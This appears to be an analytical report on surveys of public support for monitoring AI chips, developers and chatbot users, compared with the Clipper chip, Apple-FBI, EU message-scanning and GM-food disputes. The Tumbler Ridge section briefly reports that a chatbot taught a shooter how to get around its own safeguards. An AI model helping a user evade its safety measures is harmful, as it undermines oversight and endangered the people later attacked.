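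This is encouraging for a deal like Plan A, but the comparison is loose. Americans have known for decades what a nuclear weapon does, and they may be less willing to admit foreign inspectors to a company's data centre than to a missile base. The pollsters also chose questions on which earlier surveys had found support in both parties, so they were unlikely to ask about a treaty that Americans dislike. Americans are less supportive of cooperating on AI, even with friendly countries. In the AI Policy Institute's earlier June survey, 55% supported international coordination on AI standards and 26% opposed it, which made it one of the least popular measures the institute tested.

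An off switch was the most popular, with 86% in the same survey agreeing that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed one and only 6% disagreeing. This may not mean strong support for the off switches in Plan A, because the statement didn't specify how the switch would work or who would control it. A respondent might have imagined an engineer shutting down a dangerous program, whereas Plan A would let either the US or Chinese government halt the chips. The agree-or-disagree format probably also inflated the figure. A fairer test would tell half the respondents that only the US government held the switch and the other half that China held one too.

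### Developers

The evidence that the public would readily accept monitoring is strongest for checks on AI developers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Two-thirds of each party would authorise a federal office to test AI, and a slightly larger share of each wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, without whom outsiders often cannot learn what a company has found in its own tests. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a large survey in which voters in politically contested areas strongly favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

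British opinion is similar. *UK Compass*, a report by the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, uses a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. The survey asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. On independent oversight, at least three times as many people chose the side that favoured regulation as chose the other side.

Support is weaker when national security officials would do the testing. Of the AI Policy Institute's eight questions on federal oversight, the one on federal national-security testing drew the least support, with 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans in favor. Gallup's 2025 survey also found that people preferred independent experts to the government as testers. Outsiders would examine a company's models in either case, so some of the resistance is probably to who does the testing rather than to testing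 itself.

These questions cover only part of what monitoring a developer would involve. A test before release examines a finished product. A duty to report large training runs would apply earlier, and government inspectors inside a company would see its unreleased models and its research. People who support testing might well support these measures too, since the burden again falls on companies, but pollsters have asked mostly about testing.

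### Users, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded 25 others before killing herself. Alexander cited this shooting as a sign that AI companies already monitor conversations. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated review flagged her messages, but did not alert the police.

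OpenAI said afterwards that the messages had not met its threshold for going to the police, which was an imminent threat. The company could set that threshold itself. According to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information when they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require them to.

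Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and came away disappointed, and the justice minister threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach. OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact with them. In September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist had revealed some of the shooter's conversations. These showed that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, a failure that a duty to report users would not have fixed.

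The best evidence of what Canadians wanted comes from the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). In mid-March, about a month after the shooting, the institute asked 4,005 adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report a user who discusses illegal or potentially illegal topics. Thirty-two percent said yes, even if the activity was only potentially illegal, and another 45% said yes only if it was illegal. Nine percent said companies should have no such duty, and 15% weren't sure.

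Altogether, 77% wanted some kind of duty to report, but fewer than half of them chose the version that would clearly have applied in Tumbler Ridge. Describing violence to a chatbot can be disturbing without being a crime, and the experts BetaKit interviewed treated the issue as one of disturbing but legal content. If the shooter's messages broke no law, the more popular rule would not have required OpenAI to report them.

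The planned legislation might have had the same gap. In April, the federal government was considering a duty to report suspected imminent violence, according to *Vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026). But OpenAI also used "imminent" as its threshold when it decided not to call the police. To produce a different decision, a law would need to define the word more broadly or have an outside body apply it.

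Age made a large difference in the Angus Reid survey, especially among men. 17% of men under 35 wanted companies to report potentially illegal activity, against 43% of men aged 55 and over. Among women, the figure rose from 25% to 46%. Outright opposition was highest among men aged 35 to 54, at 19%, and lowest among the oldest women, at 2%. Younger adults tend to use chatbots more, so they may have been thinking of their own conversations, and older people of somebody else's. Even so, a majority of every group wanted some duty to report.

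#### Scanning as well as reporting

To find the few illegal conversations to report, a company's software has to scan all of them, but Angus Reid asked only about reporting. Some respondents may have known that OpenAI already scans conversations, and others may not have thought about how the company would find the illegal ones. Support might be lower if the question first explained that the software would scan respondents' own messages.

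Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring a chatbot. The sociologist Mike Zajko worried that compulsory sharing with the police would add to the existing risks of companies holding so much sensitive information.

Readers of The Logic, a Canadian business news site, had similar worries but mostly supported reporting anyway. El Shennawy writes that 77% of those who answered its survey wanted a duty to report suspected violence, although fewer than 1% greatly trusted technology companies to protect their personal data. These subscribers chose to respond and don't represent Canada. But they tend to follow technology closely, and their answers show that people can distrust a company with their data and still want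 it to call the police.

Both surveys followed a massacre that had been in the news for weeks, and there are no earlier results to compare them with. Bostrom predicted that a catastrophe would make people accept much more surveillance. The Canadian figures are consistent with his prediction, but Canadians might have given the same answers before the massacre.

### The whole population, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

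In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) explains that Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred the use of its model, and Anthropic sued the government on 9 March.

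Several pollsters asked about the dispute within about two weeks, and an opinion article in Common Dreams misreported one of the results. It claimed that 76% of respondents in a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed letting the government force AI companies to hand over unrestricted access for surveillance. The advocacy group's questionnaire, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), shows that the 76% came from a much softer question. The group told 2,200 adults that some experts warn of "unprecedented government surveillance of Americans' daily lives" and asked how concerned they were about this possibility; 47% were very concerned and 29% somewhat concerned.

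The headline of the group's own press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), also overstates the support its survey found for limits on surveillance. The three-quarters figure fits the share who were concerned about surveillance. When the survey asked directly about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, 57% supported them and 26% were opposed.

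The question in the Common Dreams article appears in another poll. On the same three days in March, Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government "should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" to technology for analysing citizens' personal data. Overall, 66% disagreed and 29% agreed. Among independents, 76% disagreed, so the article's writer may have mixed up the two polls. Demand Progress, the campaign group that published the poll, reports both figures correctly in its press release, *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

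The poll also asked about compelling access for military operations, which makes it possible to separate dislike of surveillance from dislike of government coercion. Opposition was 53%, 13 points lower than for personal data. Republicans supported compelled access for military use by 55% to 36% but opposed it for personal data by 52% to 40%. Much of the opposition therefore came from what the government would do with the technology.

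People didn't necessarily side with the company either. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refuses such uses, 41% wanted it to negotiate limits, 12% to require the company to comply, and 16% to ban the company from doing business in the country, while 31% weren't sure. *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults in late February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

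Opposition to mass surveillance was similar across the polls. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously, and 24% said it should. In the Morning Consult survey, 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and 30% thought it was necessary for safety. Including safety as a reason for surveillance may explain part of the lower opposition in that survey. Republicans were almost evenly split, at 45% to 40%.

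The dispute was about the government using AI to watch people, whereas chip registers and safety tests let the government watch AI. Many voters clearly oppose the first and support the second. Network taps that can read what people ask an AI have elements of both, and the polls suggest that opponents would gain support by describing them as surveillance of citizens. Advocates would then have to convince voters that the taps could send out only an agreed report.

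### Suspects and everyone else

Put side by side, the results don't follow the number of people whom each measure affects.

| Measure | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security checks on exported AI chips | 60% | 15% | AI Policy Institute |
| Compulsory safety tests before a model's release | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
| A duty to report chatbot users, at least for illegal activity (Canada) | 77% | 9% | Angus Reid Institute |
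| Government use of AI to track citizens continuously | 24% | 62% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Compelled access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data | 29% | 66% | Data for Progress |

The surveys differ in wording, country and date, so small differences in support are not meaningful. But a duty to report chatbot users, which would affect millions of people, was at least as popular as checks on a handful of chip exporters. People may care less about how many others a measure affects than about whether it targets someone who has done something suspicious.

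YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American citizens in June, supports this explanation. Three-quarters found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 69% said the same about suspected domestic extremists. Only 24% found it acceptable to monitor US citizens in general, while 60% found it unacceptable. For gun owners, 40% found monitoring acceptable and 43% found it unacceptable.

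Respondents set the same limit for nearly every kind of information. About 60% accepted government monitoring of a citizen's location, phone calls or text messages only during a criminal investigation of that person, and no more than 6% said it was always acceptable. Similarly, 70% of respondents to a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI monitoring without a court-issued warrant violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

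The YouGov survey counts against the first premise of the argument that people would be easily persuaded to support monitoring, which is that they already accept being watched. Alexander gave his bank as an example. In the survey, 6% thought it always acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's financial transactions, 58% only during an investigation, and 26% never. Respondents may have pictured an official reading their statements rather than a bank checking a passport, so the question is an imperfect test. But about three-quarters also thought that government surveillance had grown over the past 25 years, and 48% thought the collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism went too far, against 8% who thought it didn't go far enough. Many Americans seem to put up with monitoring that they would rather not have.

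That weakens the case for chip tracking less than it sounds, because a chip register doesn't record anyone's bank transactions. Advocates could stop citing the bank as a precedent and argue instead that the register doesn't intrude on people. Their argument would then depend more on the second premise, that monitoring AI would intrude very little on most people.

#### Giving up privacy for safety

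People are a little more willing to accept monitoring of everyone when they are told it would make them safer. YouGov asked whether people would sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, and 34% said they would, 38% said they wouldn't and 28% weren't sure. Only 20% of the same respondents called the collection of Americans' phone and internet data justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime, while 59% called it an unnecessary intrusion. Only the first question assumed that giving up privacy would reduce crime and terrorism, so much of the resistance may come from doubt that surveillance makes anyone safer.

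Facial recognition divides people more evenly. Only 9% thought the government should always be free to identify citizens' faces in public. But fewer than half (43%) would ban the police from using the technology, and 35% opposed a ban, so some people who dislike universal tracking would still let the police use facial recognition.

The survey also gives a rough measure of the chilling effect that Schneier and Penney described. A quarter of respondents said they had at some point decided not to post or send something because the government might be monitoring it. People can misremember why they kept quiet, and the question doesn't measure how much AI would add to the effect, but a quarter of respondents is still a large share.

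In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters said AI hurts people's privacy and 13% said it helps, a more negative result than for jobs or the economy. This worry probably makes people more supportive of monitoring if they blame AI companies for it, and less supportive if they blame the government.

The British public is very keen to regulate AI but seems more hesitant when a policy involves records about ordinary people. Respondents to the *UK Compass* survey strongly backed independent oversight, but they were almost evenly divided on digital ID, an official electronic proof of identity. They were also split, by seven points, on whether the National Health Service should share patients' data with technology companies to improve services. The same people answered all of these questions, so the difference can't come from comparing separate samples.

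### Whether people trust the monitor

Monitoring gives information and power to whoever does it, and most Americans doubt that the government would use either well. A January poll by Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that in May, two-thirds of adults thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI. In the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them.

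Voters who think officials are too slow to understand AI might accept monitoring by an inspectorate with better engineers, but voters who think officials would spy on their opponents might prefer that the inspectorate stay incompetent. The Fox and CBS questions mostly measure doubts about competence, but fear of abuse is common too. In the YouGov survey, 72% were at least somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers to target political opponents or suppress dissent. MeriTalk's *CDT Research Finds 74% of Americans Concerned About Government Data Privacy* (2026) reports a similar level of concern about the privacy and security of the personal data that agencies hold.

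Many people want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt its ability to do so. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) found in June that 68% of Canadians wanted the government to regulate AI and technology companies heavily, even if development slowed, while three-quarters doubted that any government could keep up with the technology. In the *UK Compass* survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it.

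The British focus groups suggest why these answers are compatible. A health service clinician complained that the industry had written the government's position on AI, and a civil servant described advisory bodies full of people from the leading AI companies. People like them distrust the government because they think it is too close to the companies, and they want it to be tougher. Their distrust is no obstacle to an independent inspectorate and might even be a reason to create one.

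#### Who should do it instead

People who distrust the government have not agreed on who should oversee AI instead. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) asked 2,840 voters who should be responsible for AI safety, and 43% chose the companies developing AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute found that most voters preferred government-led to company-led safety standards. Many voters probably want companies to be responsible for making AI safe but also required to meet government standards, as carmakers are, which would explain both results.

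When people choose whom they trust most with decisions about AI, an independent body comes first, but not by much. In the Morning Consult survey, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, compared with 14% each for the military and AI companies. A quarter didn't know whom to trust. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI. That figure is much higher because respondents could approve of several testers. Most people therefore accept independent testing, even though few of them have a firm favourite.

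Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Navigator Research found in December 2025 that 23% trusted Democrats more and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. The Navigator result suggests that many people who named a party in the Fox poll had little confidence in that party.

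#### Trust follows the president

The share of Americans who lack confidence in the government on AI has hardly changed since 2023, according to Fox News, but the partisan makeup of that group seems to have shifted. In the 2024 Pew survey, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence. In Fox's January 2026 poll, with Donald Trump in office, Republican men and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which most people were confident. CBS News found in May that most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with people trusting regulators more when their own party appoints them.

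Support for sharing data also depends on which agency requests it. YouGov asked how often technology companies should share customers' data when a government agency requests it, keeping the data and companies the same but changing the agency. For the FBI, 35% said always or usually and 16% said never. For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, 27% said always or usually and 31% said never.

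These results suggest that a monitoring scheme would be harder to keep than to pass. An agency that checks AI chips or developers for a decade would probably serve under presidents of both parties, and each change of president could turn some of its supporters into opponents. A board with members from both parties, or with fixed terms longer than a president's, might keep more supporters. Pollsters could test this by describing the same inspections to everyone and changing only who carries them out.

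## Earlier disputes in which the public and technical experts differed

Governments have several times wanted monitoring that technical experts opposed. In three disputes, over encrypted telephones, a locked iPhone and Europeans' private messages, the experts got most of what they wanted, whether or not the public agreed with them. But in Europe, public opposition kept out genetically modified crops that most scientists consider safe.

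### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Two federal agencies would hold the keys, according to Senator Patrick Leahy's testimony, reproduced by Elon University. Investigators could use the keys once they had authority for a wiretap. Law-enforcement agencies wanted to keep track of drug dealers, terrorists and spies, according to Time (1994).

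Time and CNN commissioned a poll of 1,000 Americans around the start of March 1994. Two-thirds put the privacy of phone calls ahead of the police's power to listen in. When interviewers told people about the Clipper chip, 80% opposed it. Most of them had probably never heard of the chip, so that result depends heavily on how the interviewers described it. The privacy question provides better evidence because it named a benefit on each side.

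Most experts also opposed the Clipper chip. One exception was Dorothy Denning, who chaired the computer science department at Georgetown University and debated the chip online with John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose archive (EFF) lists the exchange. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the most widely used public-key encryption method, wrote a rebuttal to her, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) set as reading for students. The critics expected criminals to avoid phones with the chip and foreign customers to refuse equipment whose keys the United States held. Schneier predicted in *High-Tech Government Snooping* that anybody who wanted real privacy would use other encryption as long as Clipper was optional, and that the government would then try to ban the alternatives.

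A government official insisted that neither a rogue police agency nor a hostile outsider could exploit the system by stealing the keys. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, embarrassed the government by finding a different flaw, which let people use the chip's encryption while locking the government out. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to recover the call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, with $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values. A computer could generate random blocks until one passed, which would take about that many attempts on average, or less than an hour.

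The administration adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone outside the government bought phones that used it, and officials abandoned the chip within a few years.

Long before most Americans had used the internet, a large majority of them rejected Clipper, a monitoring scheme that most cryptographers also rejected. This counts against the argument that monitoring would be easy to sell, and especially against its premise that it is mostly technical people who fear surveillance. But Clipper would have put a means of eavesdropping in people's own telephones, so it resembles network taps that can read what people ask an AI much more closely than it resembles a register of data-centre chips.

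Clipper failed because it depended on customers choosing it. Public opinion probably didn't defeat it either. Schneier complained that the administration had bypassed Congress by issuing a technical standard, so no legislator had to vote for an unpopular measure.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to help, but Apple refused.

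This time the best poll favoured the government. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) reports that 51% of adults thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Three-quarters of the public had heard at least a little about the order. The question, printed in Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), gave in random order the FBI's argument that the phone was important to its investigation and Apple's argument that unlocking it could compromise other people's security. With 1,002 respondents, a 13-point lead is too large to be due to chance. Even iPhone owners were divided, with 47% for unlocking and 43% against, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Finds More Americans Support FBI Than Apple*.

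WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, pointed out that the court had ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the phone's passcode, not to unlock the phone itself. Apple would have to write new software to get around a feature that would erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses. Most security specialists who spoke publicly sided with Apple because somebody might steal that software, or another court might demand it for the next phone. Respondents who thought an engineer would simply open one dead man's phone were judging a different request from the one the specialists opposed.

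Other polls had different results from Pew's. Elmer-DeWitt (2016) collected a week's worth of them and found that internet polls strongly favoured Apple, though people who choose to answer such polls tend to care about technology. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, 46% agreed with Apple's refusal and 35% disagreed. The public seems to have been divided, and to have leaned towards the FBI when a pollster put both arguments to a random sample.

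Seven specialists in iPhone security and cryptography, including Schneier, filed a brief supporting Apple. The court never ruled on their arguments. In late March, the government withdrew its request because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. Two senators then drafted a bill requiring companies to hand over readable data under a court order, but Congress never passed it.

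The FBI got into the phone, and Apple and its supporters avoided a precedent that would have let courts order such software. The experts did not need to persuade most Americans, because Apple only had to refuse for several weeks while the FBI looked for help elsewhere.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that its critics call "Chat Control". Its most disputed part was the detection order, which would have let a court or an independent authority make a company scan its users' messages if the service carried a significant risk of abuse and milder measures had failed. An order could last up to 24 months for abusive images and 12 months for grooming. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that these orders would have covered services with end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender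 and the recipient from reading a message. The company would have had to scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them.

#### What Europeans told pollsters

The Commission's home affairs department, which was responsible for the proposal, commissioned a survey of 26,270 adults in all 27 member states in the summer of 2023. The European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) reports that 78% supported the proposed law and 13% opposed it. Large majorities also supported scanning encrypted messages. ECPAT International, a network of groups against the sexual exploitation of children, and the British charity NSPCC got similar results in a joint survey that year.

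Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, had already obtained the opposite result from a YouGov survey that asked 10,265 people in ten countries about scanning. He commissioned it, apparently in 2021, while negotiating an earlier, temporary law on voluntary scanning. In November 2025, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, asked a random sample how important encryption was to them. The question did not mention children.

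| What the question described | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A law that could oblige services to detect abuse where there is a significant risk | 78% support, 13% oppose | European Commission |
| Detecting abuse and grooming in encrypted messages on a risky platform | 83% support | European Commission |
| Giving up some online privacy if it helps to protect children | 71% willing | ECPAT International |
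| Automatically searching every citizen's mail and messages for suspicious content | 18% support, 72% oppose | Breyer |
| Protecting one's own private messages with encryption | 77% call it important | FRA |

Both sponsors chose wording that helped their own case. In a later critique, Breyer objected that the Commission's questions described software that detects "child sexual abuse material and grooming conversations", as if it never flagged anything else. His own survey mentioned the high risk of false alarms and described the scanning of everyone, whereas the Commission's described action against a dangerous platform. Yet a single order against a large messaging service could fit both descriptions. Americans accept monitoring of suspects far more readily than monitoring of citizens in general, so it isn't surprising that Europeans' answers also depended on which one a question brought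 to mind.

In the Commission's survey, support grew over successive questions. When first asked about a legal duty, 55% wanted one in certain circumstances and 41% preferred to let companies act voluntarily. After learning that few companies did so, 58% wanted a duty. The 78% came last, after interviewers warned that all detection in online exchanges would become illegal if the EU did not agree on the law in time. The headline claim that 96% ranked detecting abuse at least as high as online privacy is no more informative, because it includes the 36% who called the two equally important. Counted the same way, 38% ranked privacy at least as high as detecting abuse.

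Still, only 2% wanted companies to do nothing. Nearly everyone wanted abusers to be found, but people had not decided how much scanning they would accept. The figures for encryption come from different surveys more than two years apart, but if they applied to the same adults, at least 60% would both value encrypted messages and support scanning them.

#### What the scientists said

In July 2023, more than 300 scientists from 32 countries published a letter against the proposal, and over 450 eventually signed. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, replied. In *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men*, Troncoso and Preneel (2023) complained that she had answered statements they never made. They said the technology was not ready. In *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, Muffett quotes a September 2025 letter stating that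 no filter could scan the messages of hundreds of millions of people accurately enough.

The objection is partly arithmetical. Suppose a service carries 100 million private pictures a day, of which 1,000 show abuse, and its software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The share of flagged pictures that really show abuse is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}000}{0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.0009$$

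or fewer than one in 1,000. About a million innocent pictures would be flagged every day. These numbers are invented, but the scientists doubt that anybody can get the error rate for new images or grooming below a few percent.

Software that looks for copies of images already known to the police makes fewer mistakes, but the scientists say it is less precise than its makers claimed and that an attacker could use it to falsely accuse innocent people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abusive images, disagrees. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that the charity's chief technology officer called such objections misconceptions, and that another member of its staff said scanning only individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

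A fifth letter, published on 1 December 2026, had 594 signatories that day, all researchers with a relevant doctorate or equivalent, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. The letter compares scanning to a camera in every living room and says, "It is clear that such a system would never be accepted by citizens." This isn't clear, because most of the surveys point towards acceptance of at least some scanning, and expertise in cryptography doesn't make someone an authority on public opinion.

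#### Where the law stands

The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt encrypted messages from detection orders. Governments argued for two more years. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory scanning altogether. According to Mondaq, the reasons were persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology. The scientists had raised the concerns about cybersecurity and reliability for years, which is fairly good evidence that they influenced the outcome. They had help from the EU's data protection authorities and from court rulings against the indiscriminate retention of communications data.

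The temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament and the governments failed to agree on an extension. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), 247 organisations that work for children condemned this as irresponsible. On 9 July, 311 members of Parliament voted against bringing the scheme back and 228 voted for it. But rejecting the proposal at that stage required a majority of all 720 members, so it went forward, and the governments adopted it two weeks later.

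The new law, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), allows companies to scan until April 2028 but does not require them to. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm each suspected case of grooming or newly found material before the company reports it. This protects innocent users from police attention, but the company's reviewers still see their messages. France accepted the law but objected to how broadly it exempts encryption, according to Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

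Negotiations on a permanent law continue. Netzpolitik.org's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports that a round in September produced no agreement on private chats, although both Parliament and the governments reject scanning encrypted ones. They disagree about whether authorities may order scanning of unencrypted messages, and whether scanning may cover part of a service or only particular suspects. The scientists consider the latest draft ambiguous about scanning on people's own devices, according to elDiarioAR's *Denuncian que el plan de la UE contra el abuso infantil*. The next round is due on 8 December.

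The experts have prevailed on encryption for now, but they have not stopped companies from scanning unencrypted content. In one survey, 83% of Europeans took the opposite side from the experts on encryption.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food is a case where the public was more worried than scientists, though it doesn't involve monitoring. In 2014, the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It reported in 2015 that 88% of the scientists thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. That 51-point gap was the widest in the study. The scientists came from every discipline, so few were crop specialists. Two-thirds of the public didn't think scientists clearly understood the health effects. GM food fits Slovic's account of what alarms people because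 it was new, hard to observe and introduced by companies without asking the public.

Europeans were similarly wary, and their governments responded by restricting GM crops. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. The EU still requires a safety assessment and authorisation for each GM crop, and labels on GM food. In 2015 it let member countries ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half did. As a result, European farmers grow almost no GM crops.

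American farmers plant GM varieties on most of their maize and soya fields, although most Americans told Pew that such food was unsafe, so distrust alone can't explain Europe's restrictions. American regulators treated most GM food like any other food, and for two decades shops didn't have to label it, so worried shoppers had little way of knowing which products to avoid. In Europe, ministers had to approve each crop, so opponents could try to block each one. European supermarkets also removed GM ingredients from their own brands, soon after officials had wrongly reassured people that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe.

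Even in Europe, people mainly blocked the GM products they could see. The EU imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and meat from animals that eat it doesn't need a GM label.

### What gave each side its power

The side trying to stop something did better in all of these disputes except the American one over GM food. A new measure has to get past legislators, courts, companies and customers, and its opponents need only one of them to refuse. Four famous cases can't establish how often this happens, since people remember disputes that ended in a dramatic defeat better than measures that passed quietly. But they suggest that a poll majority helps people who want a new measure less than it helps people who want to prevent one.

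Experts can prevent a measure they oppose by demonstrating that it won't work, or by arguing against it in court or to legislators. Demonstration is the most powerful method, as Blaze showed with Clipper, because officials can't rebut a successful attack by finding an expert who supports the measure. Arguments are weaker because the other side usually has experts too. Denning defended Clipper, and the Internet Watch Foundation defends scanning. But lawmakers who already have doubts can use technical arguments to justify them, even when polls favour the measure.

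Experts and the companies that employ them can also refuse to build what a government wants. Apple's refusal worked partly because nobody else could easily write and approve software for its phones. The refusal mattered less once the FBI found another way in. The messaging service Signal has said it would leave Europe rather than weaken its encryption. Such threats depend on users valuing the service enough to complain if it disappears.

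A worried public can oppose a technology without a technical argument, through shops, local politics and any approval that a politician has to sign. Opponents of data centres already press local officials to refuse building permits. An AI expert who tells these opponents that the technology is safe may have no more effect than the 88% of scientists had on European ministers.

#### How AI is different

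In the encryption disputes, most specialists thought the government should leave the technology alone. Many AI specialists want the government to regulate AI, judging by Pew's 2024 survey and the letter from company employees. A politician who proposes inspections of data centres can therefore find well-known researchers to testify in favour, which supporters of the Clipper chip struggled to do.

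That advantage won't extend to every kind of monitoring. A tap on people's conversations, or an off switch that a hacker might find, raises the old objection that other people may exploit access built for the government. Most AI researchers also favour open-source models, so a ban on new ones could alienate many who would otherwise support oversight. The Chip Security Act has already met technical objections of this kind. If a researcher showed that its location checks were easy to fool, as Blaze did with Clipper, that could hurt the bill more than an unfavourable poll would.

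A simple register of chips is harder to attack in this way. Inspectors who count machines in a data centre don't need to pick a few incriminating messages out of millions, so false alarms are a much smaller problem. People who wanted private phone calls in 1994 could switch to a rival product, but chip buyers couldn't easily do the same because only a few companies in the world make advanced AI chips.

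The small number of chip makers also gives each of them influence. A government that needs Nvidia or TSMC to change its products can't turn to another company, just as the FBI could not at first do without Apple. But Apple could refuse and keep selling phones, and its customers had reason to be grateful. A chip maker that refuses the conditions of an export licence loses the sale, and the American government already attaches such conditions to chips bound for China. Chip makers therefore have less leverage from refusing than Apple had, and more reason to lobby against new rules before governments adopt them.

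## Whether opinion turns into votes and laws

Political scientists have compared public opinion with law on far more issues than those four disputes, and since 2024 American politicians have decided whether to enact several AI bills that had majority support.

### Why majorities often lose

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, health care and education, and compared it with the policies each state had. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Opinion still mattered, because states were more likely to have adopted policies with more support, but a bare majority was often not enough. Policy matched opinion more often on issues that attracted a lot of attention.

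In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper explains why voters' attention matters. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Hardly any voters cared about these rules, and organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. They lobbied, sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and understood the subject better than most ministers and journalists. Managers found executive pay harder to control, because voters were angry about it and a minister who deferred to the managers could lose votes.

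If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best when a question is technical and few people are paying attention. Leicht argued much the same in 2025 about the "tech right", the investors and officials around President Trump who want light regulation. They bring the president money and expertise but few voters, so they win on subjects that most people ignore, such as cryptocurrency. He expected them to lose influence as AI became a bigger issue.

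Politicians can also fail to follow opinion because they misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) and found that politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies in their districts. One likely reason is that Republican voters contacted them more. In 2019, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found similar errors among senior staff in Congress, and the errors were worse among staff who relied more on business groups.

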